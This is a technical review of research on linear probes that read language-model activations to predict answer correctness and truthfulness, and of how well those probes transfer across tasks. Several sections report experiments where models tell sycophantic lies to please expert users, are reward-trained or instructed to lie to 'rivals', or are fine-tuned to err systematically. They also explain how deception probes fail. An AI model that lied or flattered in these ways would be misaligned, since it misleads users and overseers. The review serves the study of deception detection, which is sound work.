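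Transfer also depends on the model. In the cross-dataset tests, probes on Llama 3.3 70B transferred well between more pairs of datasets than probes on any of the smaller models. Size can't be the whole explanation, because *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) finds large differences between small models. It moves correctness probes among three question sets without refitting them and measures how far their accuracy exceeds that of always guessing the more common outcome. For a Llama model, this advantage shrank only from 18.9 to 15.2 percentage points after transfer. For a Gemma and a Qwen model, the transferred probes did worse on average than the constant guess. Because the measure is accuracy, these failures could come from either a misplaced threshold or a poor ranking.

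### From one kind of mathematics to another

Lugoloobi and colleagues mainly asked whether a model's success on mathematics and programming problems can be forecast before it starts to write. To test transfer, they used three mathematics datasets: GSM8K, the harder problems of MATH, and AIME, a competition for strong school students. The model answered each problem five times, and they labeled the problem by whether the most common answer was correct. Their probes were logistic regressions on activations at the end of the prompt, and they chose the layer and token position on validation data. They trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on all three.

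Probes trained on GSM8K itself had AUROCs of 0.63–0.78 across models and settings. For Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, the score was 0.777, compared with 0.601 for the direction trained on trivia, also tested on GSM8K. The two studies differ in prompts, labels, type of probe and training data, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of training on trivia. But the scores from training on GSM8K confirm that a probe can make a useful forecast before the model begins to write.

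Probes trained on MATH predicted fairly well whether answers on GSM8K would be right. Their AUROCs were 0.69–0.73 for six of the seven combinations of model and reasoning effort, and in two of those six the MATH-trained probe beat the one trained on GSM8K. The exception was the probe for a version of Qwen 7B trained on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1, which scored 0.515.

Transfer in the other direction depended more on the model. For three ordinary Qwen models, a probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.76–0.80 on MATH, 5 to 8 points below a probe trained on MATH itself. For the DeepSeek-trained model and GPT-OSS-20B, which has adjustable reasoning effort, the scores were 0.54–0.66, a loss of 15 to 31 points. These models reason at length, and easy word problems seem to be poor training data for predicting their failures on hard problems. One possible reason is that the training data contained too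 few failures, since GPT-OSS-20B solved 90–94% of GSM8K.

The extreme AIME results are weak evidence because the test has only 30 questions. The smallest Qwen model solved one of them, so the GSM8K-trained probe's perfect AUROC of 1.000 shows only that it ranked this question first. At high reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-20B missed two, so the AIME-trained probe's AUROC of 0.286 depends only on how it ranked those two against the rest.

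AIME also distorts one of the paper's main findings, that forecasts become less reliable as the model reasons more. Averaged over the three datasets, the AUROC for GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort. About four fifths of that drop comes from the 30 AIME questions. On MATH, AUROC rose only from 0.848 to 0.855. Another competition dataset, AMC, provides better evidence for the finding. On its 2,975 test problems, AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.691.

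Probes trained on different mathematics problems may all rely partly on how hard a problem would be for people. AMC problems come with difficulty ratings based on students' results, and Lugoloobi and colleagues could predict these ratings from the model's activations with a rank correlation of 0.83–0.87, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They could predict the model's own success rate with a correlation of only 0.40–0.64. A signal of human difficulty should carry over to other mathematics problems, but become less useful as the model gets better at problems that people find hard. It can't be the only signal, because the probe trained on success predicted the model's failures better than the human ratings did.

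The wording of a problem also predicts much of its difficulty. On MATH, a text baseline that used only word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.76–0.78 in distribution, compared with 0.84–0.86 for the activation probes. On GSM8K, the baseline reached only 0.57–0.58 for the two Qwen models specialized in mathematics. Lugoloobi and colleagues don't report a text baseline for the transfer tests, so it is unclear how much of the transfer from GSM8K to MATH depends on the activations. They also didn't test transfer between fields, such as from mathematics to programming.

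They then used the probes to route problems among five options: two 7B models and GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of effort. For each problem, the router picks the option with the highest value of

p − λc,

where p is the probe's estimate of success, c the normalized cost and λ the weight given to cost. On MATH, one setting reached 91.7% accuracy for $10.35. Always using GPT-OSS-20B at high effort gave 92.0% for $40.00. The saving is real, but most of it doesn't require a probe, because always using medium effort gave 91.4% for $11.78. On GSM8K, the router only matched the accuracy of a 7B mathematics model that was slightly cheaper to use alone.

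### When the forecast has to be a probability

A router needs more than a good ranking, because it weighs the estimated chance of success against cost. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested whether probes give accurate probabilities on new datasets. They sampled 100 answers to each question and used the share of right ones, μ, as the target. A single answer would be a noisy label: if a model gets a question right half the time, one attempt amounts to a coin toss, while the average of 100 attempts has a standard error of 0.05. They graded each probe by its Brier score,

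(1/N) Σ (sᵢ − μᵢ)²,

where sᵢ is the probe's forecast for question i. Lower is better.

Yang and colleagues trained linear probes for three models on each of seven datasets and tested each probe on all seven. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3-8B. SimpleQA consists of obscure factual questions.

| Training dataset | TriviaQA | SimpleQA | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.116 | 0.059 | 0.241 | 0.127 | 0.126 |
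| SimpleQA | 0.426 | 0.031 | 0.437 | 0.223 | 0.396 |
| GSM8K | 0.216 | 0.518 | 0.038 | 0.068 | 0.112 |
| MATH | 0.324 | 0.857 | 0.041 | 0.047 | 0.136 |
| MMLU | 0.264 | 0.622 | 0.040 | 0.070 | 0.099 |
| *Model's average accuracy* | 60% | 3% | 94% | 83% | 79% |

They conclude that probes transfer reasonably well within a subject, especially mathematics, but inconsistently between subjects. In one of the worst failures, the MATH-trained probe scored 0.857 on SimpleQA, equivalent to a typical error of 0.93, so it predicted near-certain success on questions that the model almost always got wrong.

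The good scores are harder to interpret because the Brier score depends heavily on a dataset's average accuracy. A constant forecast c scores

(c − μ̄)² + σ²,

where μ̄ and σ² are the mean and variance of the success rates. When a model solves 94% of the questions, σ² can't be large, and any forecast near 0.94 does well. On GSM8K, Yang and colleagues also asked Qwen3-8B for its confidence and rescaled the replies to fit success rates on training questions. The result had a rank correlation of only 0.06 with the true success rates, yet its Brier score was 0.041, the same as that of the MATH-trained probe. A good score on GSM8K therefore says almost nothing about whether a probe can tell which problems the model will miss.

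The move from GSM8K to MATH is better evidence of transfer for this model. The GSM8K-trained probe scored 0.068, better than the rescaled confidence (0.082) but worse than a MATH-trained probe (0.047). For Olmo 3 7B, the second of the three models, the transferred probe scored 0.050, the same as the rescaled confidence.

Without a probe, an operator who has no labels from the new dataset would naturally assume that the average accuracy on the old dataset still applies. On SimpleQA, forecasting Qwen3-8B's trivia average of 60% for every question would score at least 0.33. The trivia probe scored 0.059, so its forecasts clearly reflected how much harder these questions are. It still did worse than a constant forecast of zero, which would score at most 0.031, but choosing that forecast would require knowing that the model nearly always fails.

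In the same comparison, transfer from trivia to GSM8K varied by model. For Qwen3-8B, always forecasting the model's trivia average would score at most about 0.17 on GSM8K, and the trivia probe did worse, at 0.241. For Olmo 3 7B and GPT-OSS-20B, the trivia probes scored 0.138 and 0.027, both better than forecasting the trivia average would have scored. GPT-OSS-20B's trivia probe also did slightly better than the probe trained on GSM8K.

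These results are compatible with the near-chance AUROCs of the trivia directions on GSM8K. A probe can give high scores to a dataset that is easy for the model without separating the problems the model will solve from those it will miss. Yang and colleagues report rank correlations only for probes tested in distribution, and even those correlations range from 0.23 to 0.46 on GSM8K. It is therefore unclear whether their transferred probes only need rescaling or also rank the questions badly.

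## Is truth represented in the same way across tasks?

Correctness probes trained on trivia transferred to some datasets but not to others, and the directions fitted to different datasets were mostly close to orthogonal. Researchers have explained failures to transfer in two ways. The first is that a model represents truth along the same direction in every task, but a probe trained on a narrow dataset misses it because the probe also picks up cues specific to that dataset. If so, better training data should help. The second is that each task has its own direction, so a probe trained on one task can't be expected to work on another, and each new kind of task needs its own labels.

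A direction can be shared across tasks in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, a single direction separates true from false on every task in a list, even if finding it required labels from all of them. In the strong sense, it must also work on tasks that weren't used to find it, which is what an operator facing a new task needs. For example, suppose truth changes only the first coordinate of the activations on trivia and only the second on arithmetic. The direction w = (1, 1, 0) then works perfectly on both, but it fails on a third task where truth changes only the third coordinate.

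### An early failure to transfer

The dispute goes back to 2023. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) had the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 summarize news articles, continue conversations using a supplied fact, and describe restaurants from a list of attributes. Annotators marked every passage that the supplied text didn't support. The paper calls these passages hallucinations, though they may be true. Probes then used the model's activations across each response to estimate whether it contained a hallucination.

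The scores are F1 values, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged responses that contain a hallucination) and recall (the share of responses containing a hallucination that the probe flags). The last column gives the F1 from flagging responses at random, at the rate that maximizes F1.

| Test task | Trained on the same task | Trained on the other two tasks | Random flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
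| News summaries | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Conversations | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

CH-Wang and colleagues describe this as a lack of transfer. That fits the restaurant descriptions, where the transferred probe did no better than random flagging. On news summaries, though, the transferred probe nearly matched the one trained on summaries. F1 also depends on the threshold. The probe trained only on summaries scored 0.06 on restaurant descriptions, so it caught fewer than one in ten of the hallucinated ones. Its threshold may have been too high, because hallucinations were about half as common in the summaries as in the restaurant descriptions. An AUROC would have shown whether the probe also ranked the descriptions poorly.

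CH-Wang and colleagues gave two possible explanations. Each probe might have overfitted to peculiarities of its task, in which case training on many tasks could reveal a common signal, or there might be no common signal. They trained probes on mixtures of only two tasks, and these did hardly better than a probe trained on the better task alone, so the experiment couldn't distinguish between the explanations.

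### Probes for seven question-answering tasks

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that each task has its own truth direction. They used three models: Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Three of their seven datasets ask for general facts: TriviaQA, SimpleQA and Natural Questions (Google searches). The others are SQuAD (questions about a passage), BioASQ (biology), SVAMP (simple arithmetic problems) and GSM8K. They labeled each of the model's own answers as right or wrong. The probes are logistic regressions on the activation at the stop token, which ends the answer, so they assess finished answers rather than forecast them.

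Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on each of seven datasets and tested it on all seven. Probes for the three general-fact datasets worked on one another's questions. The biology and mathematics probes did not transfer well, and performance dropped substantially between most pairs of datasets. The main results come from the last layer of the Qwen model, but results were similar at a layer three quarters of the way up and in the other two models.

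They then compared the probes' weights using cosine similarity. It was below 0.5 for most pairs of datasets and above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which also transferred well. Calling the probes "orthogonal" overstates how different they are, since a cosine of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Across all pairs, the cosine correlated with transfer performance at 0.59, so it accounted for about a third of the variation.

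A second comparison used sparse probes, which are trained with a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty makes most weights zero, and the coordinates with nonzero weights are the probe's support. The sparse probes were as accurate as the ordinary ones, but for most pairs of datasets, the two probes' supports overlapped by less than 15%. For TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the overlap was more than 30%.

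Azizian and colleagues also looked for a direction that works across tasks by combining datasets:

- A probe trained on six datasets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. A more complex nonlinear probe did no better, even when they tuned its settings on the seventh dataset.
- They restricted the probe for the seventh dataset to weighted sums of the other six probes' directions and used the seventh dataset's labels to choose the weights. This also did worse than an unrestricted probe.
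- A probe trained on all seven datasets came close to the seven separate probes, and simply adding the separate probes' weights worked about as well.

The first two results are good evidence against a strongly shared direction. If each of the six probes had contained a common direction plus something specific to its own dataset, a suitable sum should have strengthened the common part and averaged out the rest. The third result is consistent with both orthogonal directions and a shared one. Azizian and colleagues also count it as evidence for orthogonality, because they expect overlapping directions to interfere when added, but the sum of seven copies of the same direction would rank the answers exactly as each copy does.

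Poor transfer also makes alarm thresholds unreliable. Azizian and colleagues wanted a probe to accept at most 30% of wrong answers on a dataset left out of training. With the default threshold, the probe accepted 34% on average, but the rate varied so much that its 80th percentile was 69%. A conformal method designed for multiple tasks lowered the average to 9%, but it also reduced the share of right answers accepted from 52% to 24%.

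### Why orthogonal probes can still share a signal

Two probes can have orthogonal weights and still work on each other's tasks. Suppose every activation is (t, t), with t = 1 for right answers and t = −1 for wrong ones. A sparse logistic regression probe needs only one of the two coordinates. If the trivia probe uses the first and the arithmetic probe uses the second, their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1). These are orthogonal and use no coordinate in common, yet each probe classifies the other task perfectly. If each probe's weights were instead the difference between the class means, orthogonality would guarantee that right and wrong answers get the same average score on the other task. Logistic regression gives no such guarantee.

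Weights can also differ in places where they hardly matter. Suppose activations vary with a standard deviation of 10 along the first coordinate but only 0.1 along the second and third, all independently of each other. Take the two probes

w_A = (1, 5, 0) and w_B = (1, 0, 5).

The two probes' weight vectors have a cosine of 1/26, or about 0.04, which is an angle of 88 degrees. But their scores have a correlation of 0.998, because the large weights multiply numbers that barely vary, leaving both scores almost entirely dependent on the first coordinate. Real activations also have most of their variation in a small fraction of the available dimensions. Training barely constrains a probe's weights in the other dimensions, so random error there can make two similar probes look unrelated.

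Azizian and colleagues also show that the activations for different tasks form separate clusters, and that the difference between right and wrong answers is small by comparison. The tasks could still share a truth direction, because shifting all of a task's activations by the same amount doesn't change the AUROC within that task. The main evidence for task-specific directions is therefore the poor transfer scores.

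### From simple facts to sycophantic lies

Short true and false statements provide some of the clearest evidence for a shared direction. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about which country a city is in and their negations, then tested the probes on negated statements about Spanish words. The probes reached accuracies of 0.96 and 0.99 on two Llama 2 models. According to *How High Is 0.6?*, a text classifier trained and tested on the same statements scores 0.50, so the wording doesn't explain the transfer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds that probes trained on simple facts also work on facts joined by "and", though they work less well on facts joined by "or".

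High transfer scores can still be misleading when datasets share a template. *Rift* (2026) trained probes on a small Qwen model's lies about one subject (geography, science or history) and tested them on the other two. The probes had a perfect AUROC, but the paper warns that they may have learned the template that all the lies followed.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of material, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B. Its datasets cover five kinds of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional (such as what happens in a novel or film) and ethical. For the first four, the user asks for a fact and the researchers supply the model's reply, either true or false. The probe is a logistic regression on activations averaged over the reply.

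The probes had an in-distribution AUROC above 0.95 on every dataset. Probes trained on one of the five kinds of truth also transferred well to the others. For example, the probe trained on definitional truth had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truth. Ying and colleagues chose the layer and type of probe to maximize transfer among these five datasets, so the scores are slightly too favorable, but choosing among so few settings can't account for results this high.

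They also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lies, the model first answered a science or mathematics question on its own. They then asked the question again with a biography of an expert user who preferred a different answer, and counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. The honest cases used the same biography and question, but the user preferred the model's original answer.

In the other dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user therefore expects a false statement, so a true one counts as a lie.

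Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on both kinds of lie. A probe that still tracked literal truth would have ranked the cases in the inverted data almost perfectly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. Their scores near 0.5 suggest that the trained probes tracked neither literal truth nor honesty once the prompt asked for dishonesty.

In the other direction, a probe trained on the inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. A score below chance makes sense because the training data labels true statements as lies. If the probe partly learned to detect true content, it would flag true statements elsewhere as lies. Most training data confounds truth with the answer that the prompt calls for, but this dataset separates them.

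Both failures depend on what counts as a lie. Someone who states a fact while playing a liar is breaking the rules of the game, but few people would call this lying. A model that adopts an expert's answer may have changed its estimate of what is right instead of hiding what it believes. Ying and colleagues reduce this second problem by keeping only cases where the model was fairly confident at first, or only those where its first answer was correct, with similar results. But an expert can talk someone out of a correct and confident answer, so some of these "lies" may be honest mistakes, which a truth probe should not flag.

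### How well geometry explains the failures

Ying and colleagues compared their probes with a cosine that takes the variation of the activations into account. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, they compute

(w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / √((w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)),

which they call the Mahalanobis cosine similarity. The numerator is the covariance between the scores of the two probes on the test data, and the denominator is the product of the scores' standard deviations. The whole expression is therefore just the correlation between the two sets of scores.

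This measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. For most pairs, the ordinary cosine was near zero whether or not the probes transferred. It was similar for transfer from definitional to empirical truth, where the AUROC was 0.99, and from sycophancy to definitional truth, where the AUROC was 0.60. Probes can therefore transfer very well even when their cosines are as low as those Azizian and colleagues found.

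The 98% is less surprising than it sounds, because a probe trained on the target dataset ranks that dataset's examples almost perfectly, and any probe with strongly correlated scores must rank them well too. An operator also can't use the measure to predict in advance whether a probe will transfer, because computing it requires a probe trained on labelled examples from the target dataset.

Fine-tuning a model to be a chat assistant seems to make its representation of sycophantic lies more separate from its representation of other kinds of truth. Ying and colleagues trained probes on four of the five kinds of truth, all but ethical truth, and tested them on sycophantic lies. For Llama 70B, the AUROC fell from 0.74 in the base model, which had only learned to predict text, to 0.62 in the chat model. For Llama 8B, it fell from 0.74 to 0.59. Even the base models' 0.74 is too low for a reliable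 detector. This comparison used stronger regularization (a penalty on large weights) than the main tests, and in two pairs of Qwen models the difference appeared only with the stronger setting. Ying and colleagues suggest that the separation may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. But fine-tuning changes many things at once, and they didn't test whether undoing the separation would make a chat model less sycophantic.

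### One probe for all domains

Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all domains together, and it did about as well on each dataset as the best individual probe. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it. But the test examples came from the same domains as the training examples, so the result establishes a shared direction only in the weak sense. A probe that combines separate directions for facts and sycophancy could do equally well. Factual probes score low on sycophantic lies, which suggests that the combined probe works on those lies mainly because its training data included them.

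They went further by removing directions one at a time. After training a probe on all domains, they took its direction v, scaled to length one, and replaced every activation h with

h − (h·v)v,

which removes everything the activation contains along v. They then trained a new probe on what remained and repeated the process. The first five directions they found are orthogonal to each other by construction, yet each one classified truth well in every domain. Orthogonal directions can thus carry much the same information in a real model too.

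After removing the shared directions, Ying and colleagues trained probes on single domains. Most of these were accurate on their own domain and near chance on the others. In a separate experiment, they erased the information that predicts one kind of truth and retrained all the probes. The retrained probes still worked on their own domains and some others, but failed on the rest. They conclude that models have some truth directions common to many domains, some common to a few and some specific to one, which would make both sides of the dispute partly right.

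A final experiment suggests that the model uses the general direction differently from the specific ones. Ying and colleagues added truth directions to the activations of Llama 8B and measured how strongly the model favored the correct answer to a factual question over a wrong one. Most domain-specific directions increased this preference slightly, while the general direction reduced it slightly. One explanation they offer is that the general direction is a sum of specific ones, which would make it shared only in the weak sense. They therefore recommend diverse training data but warn that a broadly trained probe may still miss new kinds of deception.

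### Why the DRIFT detector transferred

Bhatnagar and colleagues report much better transfer in *DRIFT*, using the same Qwen model as Azizian and colleagues. They trained their detector on one of four datasets and tested it on the other three. Most AUROCs were between 0.72 and 0.88 when the detector read only the question, and between 0.75 and 0.93 when it also read the answer. Question-only detectors trained and tested on the same dataset scored between 0.82 and 0.87 at their best layers, so moving to a new dataset probably lowered some AUROCs by 0.10 or more.

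| | Azizian and colleagues | Ying and colleagues | Bhatnagar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| Label | Is the model's answer right? | Is the statement true, or the reply honest? | Is the model's answer right? |
| Layer | 28, the last | 33 | 19 |
| Tokens | End of the answer | Average over the reply | Question, with or without the answer |
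| Probe | Logistic regression | Logistic regression | Small neural network |
| Transfers well between | General-fact datasets | Five kinds of truth | Most pairs of its four datasets |
| Transfers badly | To and from biology and mathematics | To sycophantic and inverted lies | No failing pair named |

The choice of datasets probably explains most of the difference. Three of the four datasets in *DRIFT* ask for general facts, and two of those, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, had the most similar probes in the study by Azizian and colleagues. The third is WebQuestions. The only clear change of task is MMLU-Pro, whose multiple-choice questions cover 14 academic and professional subjects and often require several steps of reasoning. Six of the twelve transfers involve MMLU-Pro. Since most transfers fell in the reported range, at least one of these six did too, but Bhatnagar and colleagues don't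 discuss them separately in their text. None of the four datasets consists only of mathematics or requires the model to answer from a supplied passage. Bhatnagar and colleagues expect their detector to detect missing knowledge but not errors in reasoning.

The layer is a less likely explanation, because Azizian and colleagues found similar failures at layer 21, close to the layer 19 used in *DRIFT*. A last-layer probe might still transfer worse. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes earlier work on models fine-tuned to give untruthful answers, in which probes on middle layers usually indicated the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes indicated the model's answer instead.

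The *DRIFT* detector can also combine information from all the question's tokens, whereas the linear probes read a single activation. On TriviaQA, this raised the in-distribution AUROC by only 0.8 points over a simpler network that read the last token, and the paper doesn't compare how well the two designs transfer. To separate the effect of the detector from that of the data, someone would have to run *DRIFT* on the seven datasets Azizian and colleagues used.

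The studies also tested truth on different kinds of text. Ying and colleagues mostly had the model process statements that another model had written, and the false ones were often easy to recognize. Azizian and colleagues labelled the model's own answers. When a model gives a wrong answer because it lacks the relevant information, it may not represent that answer as false. A model could therefore have a shared direction for statements it can recognize as true or false, while the signs of its own mistakes differ from task to task.

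*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* supports this distinction, because it finds that probes transfer well from arithmetic to facts when the model only has to process finished statements. At layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities, and 1.0 when the prompt asked the model to judge the statement. Mathematics and factual recall can therefore share a direction, at least for equations with a single operation.

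The same paper also shows that the result can change with the layer. Probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" separated true statements of this kind from false ones almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, the same probes scored false negated statements above true ones almost every time (AUROC near 0). By the middle layers, they worked on both kinds of statement. Someone who studied only layer 7 would have concluded that affirmative and negated statements have opposite truth directions.

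Difficulty limits transfer even when the subject stays the same. A probe trained on statements that count how many of two cities are in a given country had an AUROC of 0.57 on statements that list five. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the activations contained the information. With two cities, the model can check each one separately, but with five it has to keep count. Longer lists also make longer sentences, so counting may not be the only cause of the drop.

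## What does a probe learn when two explanations fit its training data equally well?

Many of the failed transfers described so far could have the same cause. The property the probe should detect is correlated with another feature in the training data, and the labels fit both. *Probing the Probes* (2025) finds that linear probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on such shortcut features. For a deception probe, the shortcut might be the writing style of the lies. For a probe that should predict whether an agent will follow a planted instruction, it might be the presence of the instruction in the conversation.

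### A worked example

Suppose a correctness probe reads activations with only two coordinates. The intended feature, a, reflects whether the model knows the answer. The shortcut feature, b, reflects how famous the person in the question is. In the training data, a averages +1 when the model's answer is right and −1 when it is wrong. b averages +2 and −2, because the model mostly gets famous people right and obscure people wrong. a and b vary independently around these averages, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

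The difference of class means is (2, 4). This is the same direction as (1, 2), so the probe's score is

s = a + 2b.

Right answers score 1 + 2·2 = 5 on average, and wrong answers score −5. Within each class, the variance of the score is 1 + 2² = 5. If you draw one right and one wrong answer at random, the difference between their scores has a mean of 10 and a variance of 5 + 5 = 10. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

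AUROC = Φ(10/√10) = Φ(3.16) ≈ 0.999,

where Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x.

Now take a new dataset in which b averages +m for right answers and −m for wrong ones. The noise is the same as before, so

AUROC = Φ((2 + 4m)/√10).

If everyone in the new questions is about equally famous, m is 0 and the AUROC drops to 0.74. If the new dataset has trick questions about famous people and easy questions about obscure ones, the shortcut may reverse. With m = −2, the AUROC is 0.03, even though a is as informative as before.

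A researcher could prevent this by choosing training questions so that famous people are equally common among the right and wrong answers. The average of b is then the same in both classes, so the difference of means is (2, 0) and the score depends only on a. The AUROC is Φ(2/√2), or about 0.92, and changing b does not affect it.

| Test data | Probe from the original data, (1, 2) | Probe from balanced data, (1, 0) |
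|---|---|---|
| Shortcut as in the original data | 0.999 | 0.92 |
| Shortcut carries no information | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Shortcut reversed | 0.03 | 0.92 |

The robust probe does worse on the original data because it ignores a feature that helps there. Someone who compared the two probes only on held-out examples from that source would pick the one that can fail badly. Adding more examples from the same source or using logistic regression wouldn't change the result, because (1, 2) is the best linear direction for the original data.

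The shortcut probe beats the balanced one on new data whenever m is above 0.62, which means the shortcut only has to keep about 31% of its original strength. To choose between the probes, you need to know how b will behave in the new data, and held-out examples from the old source can't show this.

Truth probes that fail on negated statements are probably a real case of this. Marks and Tegmark suspected that such probes detect features that merely correlate with truth in the training data, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes an earlier finding that closely matches the worked example. A direction learned from affirmative statements alone mixes truth with a feature that depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negated. Adding negated statements to the training data separates the two.

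### When the truth and the expected answer are the same label

In some training data, two labels agree in every case. *The Truth Was Never Gone*, by Dylan Jayabahu, calls this perfect aliasing and studies it with a simple game. The prompt tells the model a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival, asks for the value, and supplies a code such as L for 0 and K for 1. The model should answer with a single letter, telling an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The letters change from trial to trial, so a probe can't succeed by matching each value to a fixed letter.

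Jayabahu used rewards to train some models to play the game and instructed others to lie to rivals. The probes are logistic regressions on the activations at the last prompt token, before the model answers. Each model has one probe trained on about 350 ally trials and another trained on 700 trials covering both roles. The label for both probes is the true bit.

On ally trials, the true bit is the same as the answer the rules call for, so training a probe on either label produces the same probe. On rival trials, the two labels are opposites, so the ally-trained probe's AUROC for the called-for answer is one minus its AUROC for the true bit.

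The table shows how well each probe ranked about 150 held-out rival trials by the true bit, using activations from the last layer. The first row averages three training runs.

| Model | Source of the lying | Lies to rivals | Ally-trained probe | Probe trained on both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Rewards | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
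| Qwen 2.5 14B | Instruction | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Instruction | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rewards, but same value to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B | Rewards, but same value to every rival | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The probe trained on both roles shows that the true bit was still present in the same activations, although the 0.006 alone might suggest that Gemma had learned to hide the truth or no longer represented it. In four reward-trained models, the cosine between this probe and the ally-trained one was 0.53 to 0.59 at the last layer. It would be −1 if this probe were just the ally-trained one with its sign flipped.

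The probe trained on both roles had twice as many examples, and Jayabahu didn't compare probes trained on equal numbers. But too little data is unlikely to explain a near-perfect reversal, especially since the ally-trained probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 at earlier layers. In one of the Gemma runs, the ally-trained probe's AUROC fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and stayed at zero from layer 29 through the last layer, 42.

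A more serious limitation is that the prompt states the bit, so the probe may only be reading a copy of it. In another version of the game, the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. For an instructed Gemma model, a probe trained on both roles did no better than chance up to layer 16 but was perfect from layer 24. When the prompt stated the bit, the probe for the reward-trained Gemma was perfect by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe in the queue version wasn't just reading a copied token. In the queue version, the ally-trained probe fell only to 0.374 and the model lied to rivals just 55% of the time, so the large reversals come only from the version with a stated bit.

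Another experiment kept the model fixed and changed the wording of the instruction to lie. Using a simpler game without the letter code, Jayabahu trained a probe on ally trials under one wording and tested it on 14 others. Its truth AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. Jayabahu also trained a new probe on ally trials for each wording, and these probes' scores ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. For one wording, the original probe and the probe trained on that wording both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the original scored 0.986 and the new one scored 0.080.

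### Alice, Bob and the choice of layer

An earlier experiment with more varied tasks has the same ambiguity. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight base models on each of twelve datasets. Each fine-tuned model answered correctly when the prompt named Alice and made systematic errors when it named Bob. For example, in Bob's version of addition, a sum counts as correct if its first digit is one too high. The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. They point out that a probe trained this way could learn either the correct answer or what the model is about to say.

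Probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output on Bob's prompts, while those on middle layers usually didn't. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which the in-distribution AUROC had at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over chance. This rule needs no labels from Bob's prompts.

They measured success as

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling is the AUROC of a last-layer probe trained on Alice's prompts with correct labels, and the floor is the AUROC of a last-layer probe trained on Bob's prompts with Bob's labels. Logistic regression at the last prompt token recovered 81% of the gap between them. The best method, which combines the activations after a "true" and a "false" answer, recovered 89%. When probes trained only on Alice's easy questions were tested on Bob's hard ones, the two methods recovered 68% and 75%, respectively.

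The last layer also still contained the correct answers. A last-layer probe trained on correct labels from Bob's own prompts reached an AUROC of 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's. In-distribution scores again predicted transfer poorly for probes trained on labels. Difference-of-means probes had relatively low in-distribution scores but did about as well as logistic regression on Bob's hard questions.

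### Correct answers and answers the model endorses

Correctness probes face a similar problem, because a model tends to judge its own answers correctly when asked to check them. A probe trained to separate right from wrong answers may therefore learn the model's verdict instead. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) looked for cases where the model's verdict was wrong. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered mathematics problems and questions about film actors, eight times each. For each question with both right and wrong answers, Lu picked one of each, asked the model whether it believed them, and kept only confident verdicts. The probes read the end of each answer, before the model was asked whether it believed it.

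Lu trained difference-of-means probes on correctness labels in one subject and tested them on the other. In all eight tests, the probes tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. The AUROC for this reversed order was between 0.57 and 0.87.

The worked example explains how this can happen if b stands for endorsement instead of fame. Suppose correctness moves the activation by α in one direction or its opposite, and endorsement moves it by β along another. When the probe's weights are the difference between right, endorsed answers and wrong, rejected ones, the average score of wrong, endorsed answers exceeds that of right, rejected ones by

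4β² − 4α².

With α = 1 and β = 2, as in the worked example, the gap is 12 in favor of the wrong answers.

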